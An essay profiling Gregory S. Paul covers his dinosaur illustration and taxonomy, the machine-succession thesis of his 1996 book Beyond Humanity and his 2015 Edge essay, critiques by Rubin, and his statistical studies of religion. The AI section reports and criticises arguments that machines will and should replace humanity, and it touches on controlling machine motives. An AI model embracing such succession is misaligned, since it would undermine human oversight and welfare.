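# Gregory S. Paul: dinosaur researcher, illustrator and writer on religion and machine minds

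## Early career and Predatory Dinosaurs of the World, 1977 to 1995

Gregory S. Paul (born 1954) is an American freelance researcher, author and illustrator. Most of his work is in paleontology, though he has no degree in the field, and his drawings and paintings did much to shape how people have pictured dinosaurs since the 1970s. He also published *Beyond Humanity* (1996) with the AI consultant Earl Cox, in which they argued that machine intelligence would replace human intelligence, and from 2005 he published statistical studies of religion and social conditions.

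### The dinosaur renaissance and the Johns Hopkins years

In the mid-twentieth century most paleontologists thought dinosaurs were slow, cold-blooded, rather stupid animals that had left no descendants, and few thought them worth serious study. From the late 1960s on, paleontologists came to see them as active, probably warm-blooded and related to birds, a shift they call the dinosaur renaissance. Conniff, in *The man who saved the dinosaurs*, traces it to August 1964, when the Yale paleontologist John Ostrom and an assistant spotted a clawed hand on a slope in Montana. The next day they dug out a foot with a sickle-shaped claw on its innermost toe. Ostrom's crew later collected more than a thousand bones from at least four animals, and in 1969 he named the species *Deinonychus*, "terrible claw". A predator that slashes with its hind feet needs speed and balance, and Ostrom concluded that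 this one had been fast, agile and alert. Over the next several years he listed more than 20 anatomical similarities between dinosaurs and *Archaeopteryx*, a bird about 150 million years old. This revived the old idea that birds descend from theropods, the mainly predatory, two-legged dinosaurs.

Ostrom's student Robert Bakker drew *Deinonychus* at full sprint for the 1969 paper, and he became the campaigner of the two. Bakker thought the case for warm-blooded dinosaurs was already strong, but Ostrom told a reviewer for The New York Review of Books that only a Jurassic thermometer could prove it.

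Paul learned his trade from Bakker, working as his informal research associate and illustrator at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore from 1977 to 1984. There he took up the idea that most dinosaurs had the metabolism of mammals and birds, and came to think that other artists were drawing them wrongly. The British paleontologist Darren Naish, who reviewed Paul's work at length in Scientific American's *Greg Paul's Dinosaurs*, points out that Bakker had already drawn galloping plant-eaters, and theropods with level backs and feathery coats, in the 1960s and 70s. Paul drew dinosaurs this way consistently, in ink and in color, and published the results in mainstream books and magazines. As a result, in Naish's view, most people now picture dinosaurs more or less as Paul drew them.

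Paul had no post, so he had to make a living from his pictures. *Gregory S. Paul* (2011), a blog post, quotes a profile of him at 56 that describes him as a full-time illustrator, author and consultant to television, museums and film-makers. He also wrote or co-wrote more than 30 scientific papers despite having no degree. Copying hurt him more than it would have hurt a salaried paleontologist, because he was losing commissions to people who had learned from his skeletal drawings. In 2011 he demanded that other artists stop using his drawings as reference, that people pay him if they used or passed on his reconstructions, and that anyone drawing their own skeletons choose poses visibly different from his. The response was angry. Naish argued that Paul deserved credit but could not stop people from working from published drawings. That seems right, and Naish also noted the irony that accurate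 skeletons matter to science largely because others can use them.

### How Paul restores a dinosaur

Paul set out his method in a 1987 chapter, *The Science and Art of Restoring the Life Appearance of Dinosaurs and Their Relatives*, subtitled "a rigorous how-to guide". The method mainly produces skeletal restorations, which are drawings of the whole skeleton in a lifelike pose, usually inside a solid outline of the body.

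The artist first measures the bones, draws them to one scale and fits them together at the joints, so that the proportions come from the specimen and not from an earlier picture. Paul wanted this done in several views, because a side view shows length and height but not the width of the ribcage. The artist then adds the muscles. The bones limit where muscles can attach and how large they can be, and living animals, especially birds and crocodilians as the nearest surviving relatives, are a guide to how the muscles were arranged. The outline of the body follows the muscles closely. Skin or feathers go on last. Large dinosaurs are given the scales known from rare skin impressions, instead of the elephant-like wrinkles that many painters had invented, and small birdlike ones are given plumage.

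Paul argued that if the artist gets the muscles right, the figure is essentially the living animal, apart from its outer covering. Most illustrators before him had looked at a mounted skeleton and guessed the rest. Even Charles Knight, an early painter of dinosaurs who knew anatomy well and whom Paul admired, gave them flabby bodies and small lizard-like muscles, although the bones suggested otherwise. Naish wrote in Scientific American that nobody had really bettered the 1987 guide, although it needed a substantial update.

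Naish reports that Mallison in 2010 and Norman in 2011 both objected that Paul's crisp black outlines hide guesswork. They argued that his process is subjective, open to bias and much more artistic than he admits. Two of the errors Naish lists support this objection, because readers could not tell from either drawing which parts came from bone and which were inferred. Paul drew plateosaurs, early relatives of the giant long-necked dinosaurs, bounding on all fours, but they could not turn their palms to the ground and so probably could not walk on four legs. He also gave the horned dinosaur *Styracosaurus* a nasal horn about twice as long as the real one, apparently following mounted skeletons.

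In fairness to Paul, anyone who draws a complete skeleton from an incomplete fossil has to extrapolate, and Naish recommends that everyone who makes such drawings present them as hypotheses, with some details left open. Paul's explicitness also made his mistakes easier to catch, because an anatomist can refute a drawing that shows a plateosaur in a definite pose with its hands in a definite position. This defense would be stronger if Paul had always printed the specimen number beside each skeleton, but his 2010 field guide omitted both those numbers and the scale bars.

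A later complaint is that artists drew dinosaurs with too little fat. In 99% Invisible's *Welcome to Jurassic Art Redux*, the artist John Conway compares the dinosaurs he and others used to draw to clothes in a vacuum-packed storage bag, with everything between skin and muscle sucked out. Artists call this shrink-wrapping. Naish, in *Dinosaurs and the Anti-Shrink-Wrapping Revolution*, attributes the fashion for skinny dinosaurs mostly to Paul's skeletal drawings. In 2012 Naish, Conway and the artist C. M. Kosemen published *All Yesterdays*, in which they drew hippos, baboons and whales by the same rules, making them unrecognizable. A camel's skeleton shows no sign of its humps, so Conway argues that a *Brontosaurus* could have had humps too.

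In Paul's defense, fat rarely fossilizes. Leaving it out is plainly wrong, but an artist who adds it has to invent the amount, and a lean figure at least stays close to the evidence. The complaint also applies only to the last two steps of the method, the outline and the covering, and Naish still insists that there are many details of bone and proportion that no competent artist should get wrong. For some species there is now direct evidence. Paleontologists found a *Psittacosaurus*, a small plant-eater, with much of its soft tissue intact, and it was chubby, with long quills on its tail.

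### Predatory Dinosaurs of the World

Simon and Schuster published Paul's first book, *Predatory Dinosaurs of the World*, in 1988 as a trade book with a technical second half. According to a review from that year on the Secular Policy Institute's site, Paul first argued that these animals were not cold-blooded, slow or stupid and that birds descended from them. He then gave an illustrated catalogue of all the important species, rearranged according to his own classification. The tone was bold, as in a line included in the quotation collection *Gregory S. Paul citáty*: "Put a leopard and a [Deinonychus] together and the former would be in trouble." Paul also suggested that some birdlike theropods had flying ancestors, an idea he developed in later books.

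The book's most lasting influence came from Paul's decision to put *Deinonychus* in the same genus as *Velociraptor*. *Velociraptor* was a small predator from Mongolia, about 2.5 meters long and weighing about 25 kilograms. *Deinonychus*, from North America, was almost twice as long and twice as tall. Paul wrote that their skulls differed no more than those of jackals and wolves, which zoologists place together in *Canis*, and he saw no critical difference in how the skulls or skeletons worked. A merged genus takes the older name, and *Velociraptor* dates from 1924 and *Deinonychus* from 1969, so Ostrom's animal became *Velociraptor antirrhopus*. Paul thought this rather a pity because he liked the name *Deinonychus*.

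Taxonomists call a merger of this kind lumping, and its opposite splitting. Finkelman explains in *You Call That a Velociraptor?* why nobody could settle the matter in 1988. Paleontologists had begun in the early 1980s to work out dinosaur family trees from shared features, but their analyses resolved only the large branches and could not yet sort out species and genera. So Paul argued by analogy, assuming that a dinosaur genus should contain as much variety as a genus of living dogs. Ostrom drew the line elsewhere, and both schemes fitted the available data.

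The dispute is partly about whether the skulls were as alike as Paul said. Finkelman cites 1996 work by Witmer and Maxwell as evidence against this, and Paul himself kept the two genera separate in his 2010 field guide. Naish (2018), in *25 Years after Jurassic Park, Part 1*, adds that no one now defends the merger and that the two animals are not even especially close relatives. The dispute is also about how broad a genus should be, which is a matter of convention that fossils cannot settle. Paul wanted one standard across the animal kingdom, but Naish argued in his Scientific American review that genera need not be equally broad in different groups as long as the people who study a group use its names consistently. Paul's renaming did poorly on that test because almost no paleontologist followed it.

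### The novel and the film

Michael Crichton did follow Paul's classification in his 1990 novel *Jurassic Park*, which calls its large, man-killing predators *Velociraptor*. Finkelman found Paul's name in the acknowledgments (page 401 of the hardcover, page 400 of the 1991 paperback) and noticed a change between the two editions. In the hardcover, a boy describes *Velociraptor* as a pack hunter like *Deinonychus*, and the paleontologist Alan Grant agrees. In the paperback, Grant adds that *Deinonychus* "is now considered one of the velociraptors", which makes sense only under Paul's classification. Smithsonian magazine's *You say “Velociraptor,” I say “Deinonychus”* (2008) also concludes from the acknowledgment and the choice of name that Crichton followed Paul, as does the paleontologist Tom Holtz in Holtz and Brett-Surman (2001).

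Ostrom, whom Crichton consulted, remembered instead that Crichton just thought *Velociraptor* sounded better. The two accounts are compatible, since Paul's book made the name defensible and Crichton may well have liked it more. Naish regards the film's animals as slightly enlarged *Deinonychus*. Witton (2020) points out that no well-matched animal of their size was known among the relatives of *Velociraptor* in the early 1990s, and prefers to see them as generic raptors that the film-makers shaped to suit the story.

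The credits of the 1993 film *Jurassic Park* list Paul as "Dinosaur specialist" alongside John Gurche, Mark Hallett and Doug Henderson, with the paleontologist Jack Horner as consultant. The main evidence for what Paul did on the film is a set of remarks that Quotewise attributes to him without giving a source. In them he describes making preliminary studies of *Tyrannosaurus* and *Deinonychus*, which Steven Spielberg and the effects team altered heavily, and seeing his skeletal drawings on the wall of Grant's trailer. Naish's Scientific American review confirms that one of Paul's skeletal drawings appears in the film. In the same remarks, Paul cheerfully takes the blame for the popular use of "raptor", a word that properly refers to birds of prey, and denies responsibility for the film's heavy-limbed *Brachiosaurus*.

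### The feather prediction

The film's raptors had bare, scaly skin. Paul had argued in 1987 and 1988 that such animals were probably feathered, because *Archaeopteryx* had feathers and the dromaeosaurs, the family of *Velociraptor* and *Deinonychus*, had very similar skeletons. No dromaeosaur fossil then known preserved feathers, and some paleontologists dismissed feathered drawings as unscientific. Others thought the idea reasonable, or even probable, but didn't expect to see proof.

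Naish, who as a student went to the premiere in a protest T-shirt demanding feathers, is unsure whether scaly skin was the more scientific choice in 1993. Scales were conservative in that paleontologists had not yet found feathers on such dinosaurs, but they were also a guess. If birds descend from animals like *Velociraptor*, feathers must have appeared at some point in that lineage, and an animal with a skeleton so close to that of *Archaeopteryx* was a good candidate to have them.

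Fossil support for Paul's argument came in 1996, when paleontologists described *Sinosauropteryx*, a small theropod from northeastern China with a mantle of short, dark filaments. It was more distantly related to birds than *Velociraptor* is, so some kind of plumage had evolved earlier than Paul's argument required. Fully feathered fossils of undoubted close relatives of *Velociraptor* followed. By 2012 the known feathered dinosaurs included *Yutyrannus*, a relative of *Tyrannosaurus* that weighed about 1.4 tonnes and had long, filamentous feathers, as Conniff recounts.

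Paul underestimated how much plumage feathered theropods had. In the "Paulian" style, they had bare legs and hands, short tail feathers, and a coat thin enough to show the body beneath. The fossils have dense plumage that hides most of the skeleton's shape, with feathers along the snout and down to the toes. The shrink-wrapping complaint is strongest here because it rests on specimens rather than speculation about body fat. Still, Paul was right about the more important point, that dromaeosaurs had feathers, a specific prediction that was unpopular with many experts.

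### Terramegathermy

Insulation mostly benefits animals that make their own heat, so feathers are good evidence that small dinosaurs did, but not that the largest ones did. A body of several tonnes loses heat so slowly that it can stay warm through bulk alone. Some paleontologists proposed that the largest dinosaurs stayed warm this way, with the low metabolism of reptiles, an idea called gigantothermy.

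Paul and Guy Leahy answered it in 1994 with a hypothesis they called terramegathermy, which Paul developed further in a 1998 paper. It holds that only animals with high resting metabolic rates can exceed about one tonne on land. The resting rate is the energy an animal uses while doing nothing, and in mammals and birds it is several times that of a reptile of the same weight. The argument is more about power than temperature. A land animal must support its weight against gravity and carry it from one meal to the next, for hours every day. Reptiles can manage short bursts of hard effort but have little capacity for sustained work, and animals with a high capacity for it tend to have high resting rates. A giant must also put on tonnes of tissue before something kills it, and reptiles usually grow slowly. Big crocodiles and sharks do not contradict the hypothesis, because water supports their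 weight.

Living animals are consistent with this idea, since every land animal that regularly exceeds a tonne today is a mammal, and the largest tortoises reach a few hundred kilograms. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because only a handful of mammal species are that large, and reptiles may be small on land because mammals already fill the places where a giant could live.

Dinosaurs' own metabolism would be a better test, if anyone can measure it. Bear (2014), in *Dinosaur Summer*, reports a study in *Science* by John Grady and colleagues, who concluded, largely from growth rates, that dinosaurs fell between cold-blooded and warm-blooded, a condition they called mesothermy. If they are right, multi-tonne animals got by on less than a mammal's metabolism. That would rule out the full version of Paul's idea, but not a modest version in which giants on land need a higher metabolism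 than a reptile's.

A chemical study published in *Nature* in 2022 poses a bigger problem for Paul's view. Jasmina Wiemann and colleagues estimated metabolic rates from traces that oxygen use leaves in fossil bone. They found high rates in theropods and in the giant long-necked sauropods, much as Paul would have expected, but rates close to those of living reptiles in *Triceratops* and *Stegosaurus*. Both of these animals weighed well over a tonne and lived on land, so if the estimates are correct, the one-tonne limit is wrong.

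## Beyond Humanity and the argument that machines will replace people, 1996 to 2015

In 1996, two years after the terramegathermy paper, Paul and Earl Cox published *Beyond Humanity: CyberEvolution and Future Minds*. Paul expected humans to go extinct as intelligent machines replaced them, but he and Cox promised that people could survive the change by becoming machines themselves. In 2015, Paul returned to the subject in a short essay that lists his assumptions one by one.

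### Two authors and a press release

Charles River Media of Rockland, Massachusetts, published the book, which has 487 pages according to Open Library's *Beyond humanity* (1996). Cox knew the computing side. On his author page at the self-publishing site Blurb, he describes himself as a classical philologist who has run three software companies of his own since 1972. The companies specialized in methods such as fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A program that uses fuzzy logic can treat a room as fairly warm instead of choosing between warm and cold.

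The publisher's press release, which Enigl (1996) forwarded to an online mailing list as *Reverse Engineering of God*, describes Cox as the founder and president of the Metus Systems Group and a consultant to many Fortune 500 companies. It lists the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, as one of those companies. It is also imprecise about Paul, calling him an "evolutionary biologist". He had published scientific papers on dinosaur evolution, but the label, which at least one critic later repeated, suggests training he never had. Neither the press release nor Cox's page explains how a dinosaur illustrator and a software entrepreneur came to write together.

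### The argument of the book

In a passage from the first chapter that Enigl also passed on, Paul and Cox say that conscious thought is entirely natural and physical, that science can find out how it works, and that engineers can then replicate it "for the purposes of personal immortality". They expected computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to combine into the most significant evolutionary development since the origin of life. Roughly, computers would have to run the mind, neuroscience would have to show what to copy, and nanotechnology could supply small enough instruments and parts.

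In Paul and Cox's account, machines would then crowd people out, much as a better-adapted animal crowds out an older one. People who did not want to disappear could upload, or transfer their minds from the brain to a machine. "First we suffer, then we die," Paul and Cox wrote, and they presented uploading as the way to escape this. They held that humanity would lose only "its physical existence as a biological life form".

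That consolation depends on timing, because engineers might build a machine that outdoes people at everything before anyone can scan a brain in enough detail to copy it. Machines would then replace people, and nobody would be able to upload.

The publisher also promised an irreverent look at the future of religion in the twenty-first century. The book presumably covers religion because engineers would compete with it if they could offer life after death.

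According to the press release, human intelligence would "probably" be replaced "within the lifespan of many who are alive today". A child born in 1996 would turn 80 in 2076, so the forecast could still come true decades from now. It is also hard to refute, because "many" could mean the middle-aged readers of 1996 or only their children.

The word "evolution" in the subtitle covers two different processes. A description of the book on the Secular Policy Institute's site credits Darwin with seeing that evolutionary change drives the universe, but faults him for missing how far the evolution of technology would change human minds. Biological evolution works on inherited variation and nobody chooses the result, whereas engineers choose what to build and companies choose what to sell. Technology can therefore change much faster than animals do, which supports Paul and Cox's argument. But these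 human choices also make it harder to claim that the outcome is as inevitable as a natural extinction.

### Moravec's timetable and Moravec's laws

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would succeed humanity and that people might move their minds into them. He thought a person could survive the move because he saw a person as a pattern that continues as long as the process in the head does, whatever material that process runs on.

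Moravec was much more specific than the publicity for *Beyond Humanity* about how long this would take. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared the nerve circuits of the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work. He estimated that matching the retina takes about a billion computations a second, roughly what one supercomputer could then perform. He calculated that a whole brain would need ten thousand supercomputers, or a million personal computers. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so a single personal computer could become a million times more powerful, and match the brain, in about forty years. He expected robots with the processing power of a reptile by 2010, of a small mammal by 2020, of a primate by 2030 and of a human by 2040.

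This estimate covers only hardware. Moravec knew that a fast enough computer would still need the software of a mind. He thought roboticists would write it by adding abilities in roughly the order animals had evolved them, beginning with sight and movement.

Moravec also thought, unlike Paul, that people could stay in charge for a long time. In his picture of about 2050, robot companies do nearly all the work and pay heavy taxes, which support the human population in a long, comfortable retirement. Robots can't vote. Their makers build the law into their motives so that they don't want to cheat, and law-abiding companies band together against any that go wrong. Moravec was little worried about keeping superior minds in bondage this way, because a designer can make a robot that enjoys serving.

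That may be too optimistic, since it requires designers to get the motives of very capable machines right and voters to keep control of companies much cleverer than themselves. But it does identify what has to go right. In his essay two decades later, Paul doesn't discuss how designers might shape a machine's motives.

### The 2015 essay

The website Edge asked its contributors in 2015 what they thought about machines that think. The biography of Paul on Edge lists his dinosaur books and leaves out *Beyond Humanity*, which is odd given the question. Paul (2015), in *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?*, opens by listing what he takes for granted:

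1. Conscious minds work in accordance with the laws of physics.
2. They can run on materials other than brain tissue.
3. People can therefore build conscious devices, and these will become more self-aware and more intelligent than humans.
4. Minds in human brains will then be obsolete and unable to compete.

Paul openly presumes all this, and he gives no argument in the essay for the first two assumptions. Many scientists would grant the first. The second does not follow from it, because a process can be wholly physical and still depend on the material it happens in. A computer model of a stomach, for example, cannot digest food. Any suitable machine can think if thinking resembles arithmetic, but if consciousness resembles digestion, a machine might produce all the right answers without being conscious.

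This was still in dispute in 2026. In *Are the AIs conscious?* (2026), published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that there is no ghost in the machine, and barely one in the human machine either. He argued that people have always seen intentions where there are none, as when they attributed the weather to gods. Cowen's position is awkward for Paul because it shows that someone can be as skeptical about souls as Paul is and still doubt that the machines are conscious.

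Whether machines can be conscious matters little to Paul's forecast that they will replace people, because a machine can take someone's job or take over the planet without feeling anything. But his approval of that outcome does depend on machine consciousness. He writes that humans have no special claim to protection, "particularly if their successors are capable of self-aware conscious thought". If the machines are not conscious, people who upload their minds die, and the civilization that replaces humanity has no conscious members.

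The fourth assumption is also questionable. Equipment becomes "obsolete" when people replace it with something better, but living things usually die out because a rival takes what they need, not merely because the rival is more capable. Mammals, as Paul knew, lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, mostly as small animals. Machines could plausibly endanger human minds by competing for the same land and energy, but Paul does not make that argument.

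Paul mainly argues that humanity is "not really in charge of the situation". In 1901 no one could build an airplane, and now people build them in garages. Shortly before Paul was born in 1954, nobody understood the structure of DNA, and now schoolchildren do experiments with it. He argues that information technology will advance in the same way until making a thinking machine is not all that hard. He expects that lots of people will then want to create or become cyberminds, his word for conscious minds that run on machines, and that laws against it will be futile. He compares the present debate to nineteenth-century discussions about whether flying machines were feasible or wise, which he thinks made no difference. In his view, there is nothing to discuss if the technology never works, and if it does work, the machines will take over "whether we like it or not".

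Paul is right that hard things get easier, and that a ban is difficult to enforce once anyone can do the forbidden thing at home. But aviation is a strange example of laws being futile. In the United States, someone who builds an airplane in a garage generally still needs an airworthiness certificate and a pilot's license to fly it, and nobody builds airliners that way. Human cloning fits his argument even less well. Dolly the cloned sheep was born in 1996, the year *Beyond Humanity* was published. Many countries forbid cloning humans and few people want it, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed case.

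Paul could answer that many people will want cyberminds, and that one success would be enough. Unlike an illegal airplane, which is only a nuisance, a single machine far more intelligent than people might be impossible to recall, so a ban would have to hold everywhere and permanently. This argument is better than the one about flight, but it shows only that a permanent ban would probably fail. Discussion and law could still affect who builds the machines, how soon, and what goals the machines have. Paul considers only a technology that never works and one that takes over, and leaves out the possibility that it works and people have some say in how.

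He also thinks the takeover would be good, for two reasons that are hard to reconcile. First, he writes that *Homo sapiens* is a badly designed product of evolution, and that trying to preserve it indefinitely is a "static conservation project" in a world where species come and go. He adds that disease has killed about half the children ever born, a figure central to his writing on religion. Second, he argues that the living world could recover the vitality it had before people if intelligence moved out of billions of human bodies.

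Paleontologists know that species go extinct, which is a useful corrective to the idea that humans are permanent. But a particular extinction is not welcome just because extinction is normal. Otherwise, people would have no reason to protect whales or to mind what they are doing to the rest of the biosphere. Paul sees no need to conserve humans, yet he recommends their removal as a benefit to all other species. He could resolve this inconsistency by saying that humans forfeit protection because of the damage they do, but that is a moral judgment that does not follow from evolution.

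According to *The End Is Only the Beginning* in *The American Scholar*, antihumanists and transhumanists agree that *Homo sapiens* is going to disappear, but transhumanists look forward to it because they expect people to turn into something better. Paul shares the antihumanists' complaint about what people do to the planet, but his remedy is the transhumanist one.

Whether the biosphere would benefit depends on what the machines do next. Computers need energy, metals and somewhere to put their waste heat, and a civilization of rapidly improving minds might need large amounts of all three. Moravec expected intelligent machinery to keep expanding until "coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought", which would leave no forests. Paul claims only that the biosphere would have the potential to recover, and he doesn't explain why the machines would allow it to.

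His title asks what the machines will think of people, and he answers mainly that they will not want slaves. People are too inefficient to be worth exploiting, and corporations already try to get by with as little human labor as they can. This is probably true, but it isn't very comforting, because machines with no use for human labor have one less reason to keep people alive.

### Rubin's objections

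In spring 2003, twelve years before the Edge essay, the political scientist Charles T. Rubin published a long criticism of *Beyond Humanity* and books like it, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in the first issue of *The New Atlantis*. He called Paul, Cox, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil "extinctionists", and found it most remarkable that they wanted humanity to end as well as predicting that it would. Rubin thought both sides were guessing about whether the technology would fail, so he asked instead whether the result would be worth having.

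Rubin first doubted that an uploaded person would still be the same person. Moravec treats the body as a minor part of who someone is, because people keep their identity even as their bodies change throughout life. Rubin replied that those changes are profound, and that the "I" of 45, with different longings and duties, is not the "I" of 16. He argued that a machine version would think far faster, have different senses and never have to forget anything. He compared its link with the original person to an adult's link with the baby in an old photograph, whom the adult knows only from what others say.

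The comparison does not quite support Rubin's point, because growing up is not usually thought of as dying, and the adult really was that baby. Copying raises a simpler difficulty. If a scan leaves the brain unharmed, the person can talk to the machine afterward and will still die in the ordinary way. Destroying the brain during the scan would prevent that conversation, but it would not make the copy any more the same person. A defender of Moravec can reply that only the pattern ever mattered, and that the person and the copy both continue it equally. Philosophers have not settled this, but anyone who promises immortality ought to have an answer, and Paul's 2015 essay has none. Paul writes of minds "uploading out of growth-limited biobrains" as if the same mind simply moved from the brain to the machine.

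Rubin quotes Moravec admitting that uploading is only a "temporary defense" against death, because an uploaded mind would have to keep replacing parts of itself to stay competitive, until its old memories ended up in a dusty archive. Paul also wants uploaded people to keep up with rapidly improving machines, so his proposal faces the same difficulty.

Rubin's second objection is that the successors may not care about anything people care about. Our lemur-like ancestors could not have imagined a good human life, and he thought the machines would differ from us more than we differ from those ancestors. Writers who promise that the machines will revive the dead or look after their makers assume that the machines will have human love and curiosity. An uploaded population might not keep its human feelings either, since beings that can redesign themselves may drop whatever they no longer find useful.

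This argument works well against confident promises, but if people cannot judge the machines' world, they also cannot know that it would be bad. Rubin answered that the burden of proof falls on those who want to give up the human world, which contains goods that people understand. Paul's appeal to the biosphere partly answers this, because a living forest might be worth having whatever the machines enjoy, but it still depends on machines whose motives he does not specify.

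Rubin's third objection is that a species may go on fighting for its place even if something better adapted is on its way. Nothing in evolutionary theory, he wrote, creates an "obligation to commit suicide". He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy most of their machines to stop them evolving any further. He also asked whether the "we" in these books included Chinese peasants or only people like the authors.

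Paul's essay does not mention Rubin, but its claim that nobody is in charge is in effect a reply to him, since there is not much point in asking whether people have a duty to help if the machines are coming anyway. Rubin had partly conceded this. He thought trying to limit computers was unpromising, because the commercial, military and medical rewards were too large and he could see no natural place to stop. He recommended a better understanding of what is good in human life, so that people would be harder to persuade that a machine was just like them or better. The two men were therefore closer on policy than their tone suggests, but they disagreed about whether people should welcome the result. Rubin's case is stronger on that question, because Paul's argument about the turnover of species explains why humans might vanish but not why anyone should be glad about it.

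Paul seems to have turned to other subjects afterwards. The recent posts on his blog, *Gregory S. Paul*, are about religion, abortion, guns and the American economy, not AI.

### The forecast in late 2026

Thirty years after the book, AI systems outperform people at many intellectual tasks, but they have not replaced human intelligence, and nobody has uploaded a human mind. Paul's claim that regulation is futile has not been properly tested. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the law should require risk assessments and outside testing, and let governments block risky training. These proposals cannot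 show that laws would work, but they do show that many people who build the technology think its pace can still be chosen. The strongest systems come from a few large companies rather than from garages, so regulators have clear targets. But models that anyone can download are only some months behind, which is closer to what Paul expected.

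## Studies of religion and society, from 2005

In 2005 Paul turned from the future of religion, one of the subjects of *Beyond Humanity*, to what religion does for societies now. American politicians of both parties had said that a healthy country needs faith in God, and some conservatives blamed the theory of evolution for violent crime. Paul thought nobody had properly checked such claims against the existing polls and statistics from other rich countries. Paul (2005) made a first attempt in *Cross-national correlations of quantifiable societal health with popular religiosity and secularism*.

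### The 2005 paper

Paul compared 17 prosperous democracies: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve countries in western Europe. He added Portugal as a poorer example. He measured belief mainly with a 1998 poll by the International Social Survey Program, whose interviewers asked roughly 23,000 people whether they were certain that God exists, how often they prayed and went to services, and whether they took the Bible literally. An earlier poll covered belief in human evolution. He measured social health by homicide, youth suicide, child mortality, life expectancy, sexually transmitted disease, and teenage pregnancy and abortion, and plotted these measures against the religious ones.

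The United States was the most religious of the prosperous countries and did worst on almost every measure. Its teenage gonorrhea rate was six to three hundred times those in the less religious countries. Child mortality rose steadily with belief, and life expectancy tended to fall, except that Denmark was secular but had a low life expectancy. Youth suicide showed no pattern.

Paul wrote that he was not trying to separate cause from effect. He did claim to have refuted the fear that a godless country must fare badly. He was right about that, and the examples of Sweden and Japan are enough to show it without statistics. But he also suggested that religion and social problems generally go together, which is much harder to establish.

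The paper appeared in the Journal of Religion and Society, an online journal at Creighton University, a Jesuit school in Omaha. Religion News Service (2005) noted that a panel of scholars reviews everything the journal publishes. The London *Times* covered the study and called Paul a social scientist. Skeptic magazine said the results undercut the idea that religion makes people more moral, while the Catholic agency Zenit (2005), in *Religion: Harmful for Society?*, said the argument had flaws. On an internet mailing list, Johnson (2005) called the study "amazingly silly" because it contradicted so much other research on the effects of religion. According to Paul's biography on Edge, MSNBC labeled him the churches' public enemy number one and the Wall Street Journal denounced him as un-American.

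### What a correlation across 17 countries can show

A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. It runs from 1, when they rise exactly in step, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises. Paul gave no such figures in 2005. He did give them in a follow-up, *The Chronic Dependence of Popular Religiosity upon Dysfunctional Psychosociological Conditions* (2009), in which he kept the same countries apart from Portugal and printed the raw data. Here are eight of the 17:

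| Country | Certain that God exists (%) | Homicides per 100,000 people | Deaths under age five per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63 | 5.56 | 8 |
| Ireland | 50 | 1.42 | 7 |
| Italy | 48 | 1.50 | 6 |
| Spain | 46 | 1.12 | 6 |
| New Zealand | 31 | 2.50 | 6 |
| France | 20 | 1.73 | 5 |
| Sweden | 12 | 1.11 | 4 |
| Japan | 4 | 1.05 | 4 |

Across all 17 countries, homicide correlates at −0.61 with Paul's overall score for secularism, so more secular countries tend to have lower murder rates. The two measures share about 37 percent of their variation, a figure found by squaring the correlation. Without the United States, the correlation shrinks to −0.26 and the shared variation to about 7 percent, which could easily be chance. The United States is the most religious country and has a murder rate more than twice the next highest, so it produces most of the pattern by itself. Among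 the other 16 countries, belief in God predicts murder rates poorly. About half of Irish and Spanish people were certain that God exists, and both countries had lower murder rates than France.

The child mortality figures support Paul's argument much better. The correlation is −0.84 with the United States included and still −0.75 without it, and the table shows deaths falling steadily as belief falls.

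Even so, a strong correlation does not show that religion causes children's deaths. Poor social conditions might make people religious, or something else might cause both. Income inequality is an obvious candidate. In Paul's data, it is also much higher in the more religious countries, and its correlation with secularism is −0.81. The blog Replication Index lists eight cross-national studies that found more homicide in more unequal societies. With so few countries, it is very hard to separate the effects of inequality from those of religion.

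Paul had 17 or 18 cases, because he was comparing countries, though he described his sample as a massive experiment on 800 million people. Some of those countries, such as Norway, Sweden and Denmark, share so much history that they hardly count as separate cases.

National averages also don't show which people within a country commit the murders. *Religion and Social Health*, a review from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, a Mormon institution, counts 69 studies linking religiosity to lower crime and delinquency for every one that found the reverse. This does not contradict Paul, because a country could have many churchgoers and many murders even if its churchgoers committed few of them.

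### Two replies in the same journal

In 2006 the journal printed two replies. Mach, Moreno-Riano and Smith (2006) wrote the first, *Religiosity, Secularism, and Social Health*. They welcomed Paul's question but thought his methods could not answer it. All three taught at Cedarville University, a Christian college in Ohio.

Their best objections are statistical. Paul reported no correlation coefficients or significance tests, so readers had to trust his reading of the graphs. He also compared variables two at a time without controlling for others. Mach and colleagues suggested that political freedom might explain crime rates, but this is a weak example because all of these countries are free democracies. Inequality or gun ownership would have been a better example.

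They also doubted the polls. The survey organizers had found no ordinary Japanese word for the concept of God and had to use a roundabout phrase. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure for Japan, but translation is unlikely to explain why the English-speaking countries differ so much. In Britain, 23 percent were certain in their belief, compared with 63 percent in the United States.

Mach and colleagues also complained, fairly, that Paul never defined religiosity or secularism. They pointed out that the United States has a secular government, but this misses Paul's point, because he was comparing populations, not governments. Britain, for example, has an established church but rather few believers.

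Jensen (2006), in *Religious cosmologies and homicide rates among nations*, objected that Paul had mainly compared the United States with other countries. Jensen used many more countries and multiple regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Some dimensions of religiosity were associated with more homicide and others with less. Paul later described the dangerous kind as a "malevolent" theology centered on fighting Satan. He also wrote that Jensen had verified his basic result, which is only half true, given the dimensions associated with less homicide.

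The choice of crimes also matters. Gelman (2012), in *Belief in hell is associated with lower crime rates*, discussed a finding that conflicts with Paul's. Paul counts only homicide, because the police have a body as evidence and definitions hardly vary between countries. Australia and Sweden report about six times as many assaults as Canada and France, and Paul reasonably doubts that Australians and Swedes are six times as violent.

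### Why the Gods Are Not Winning

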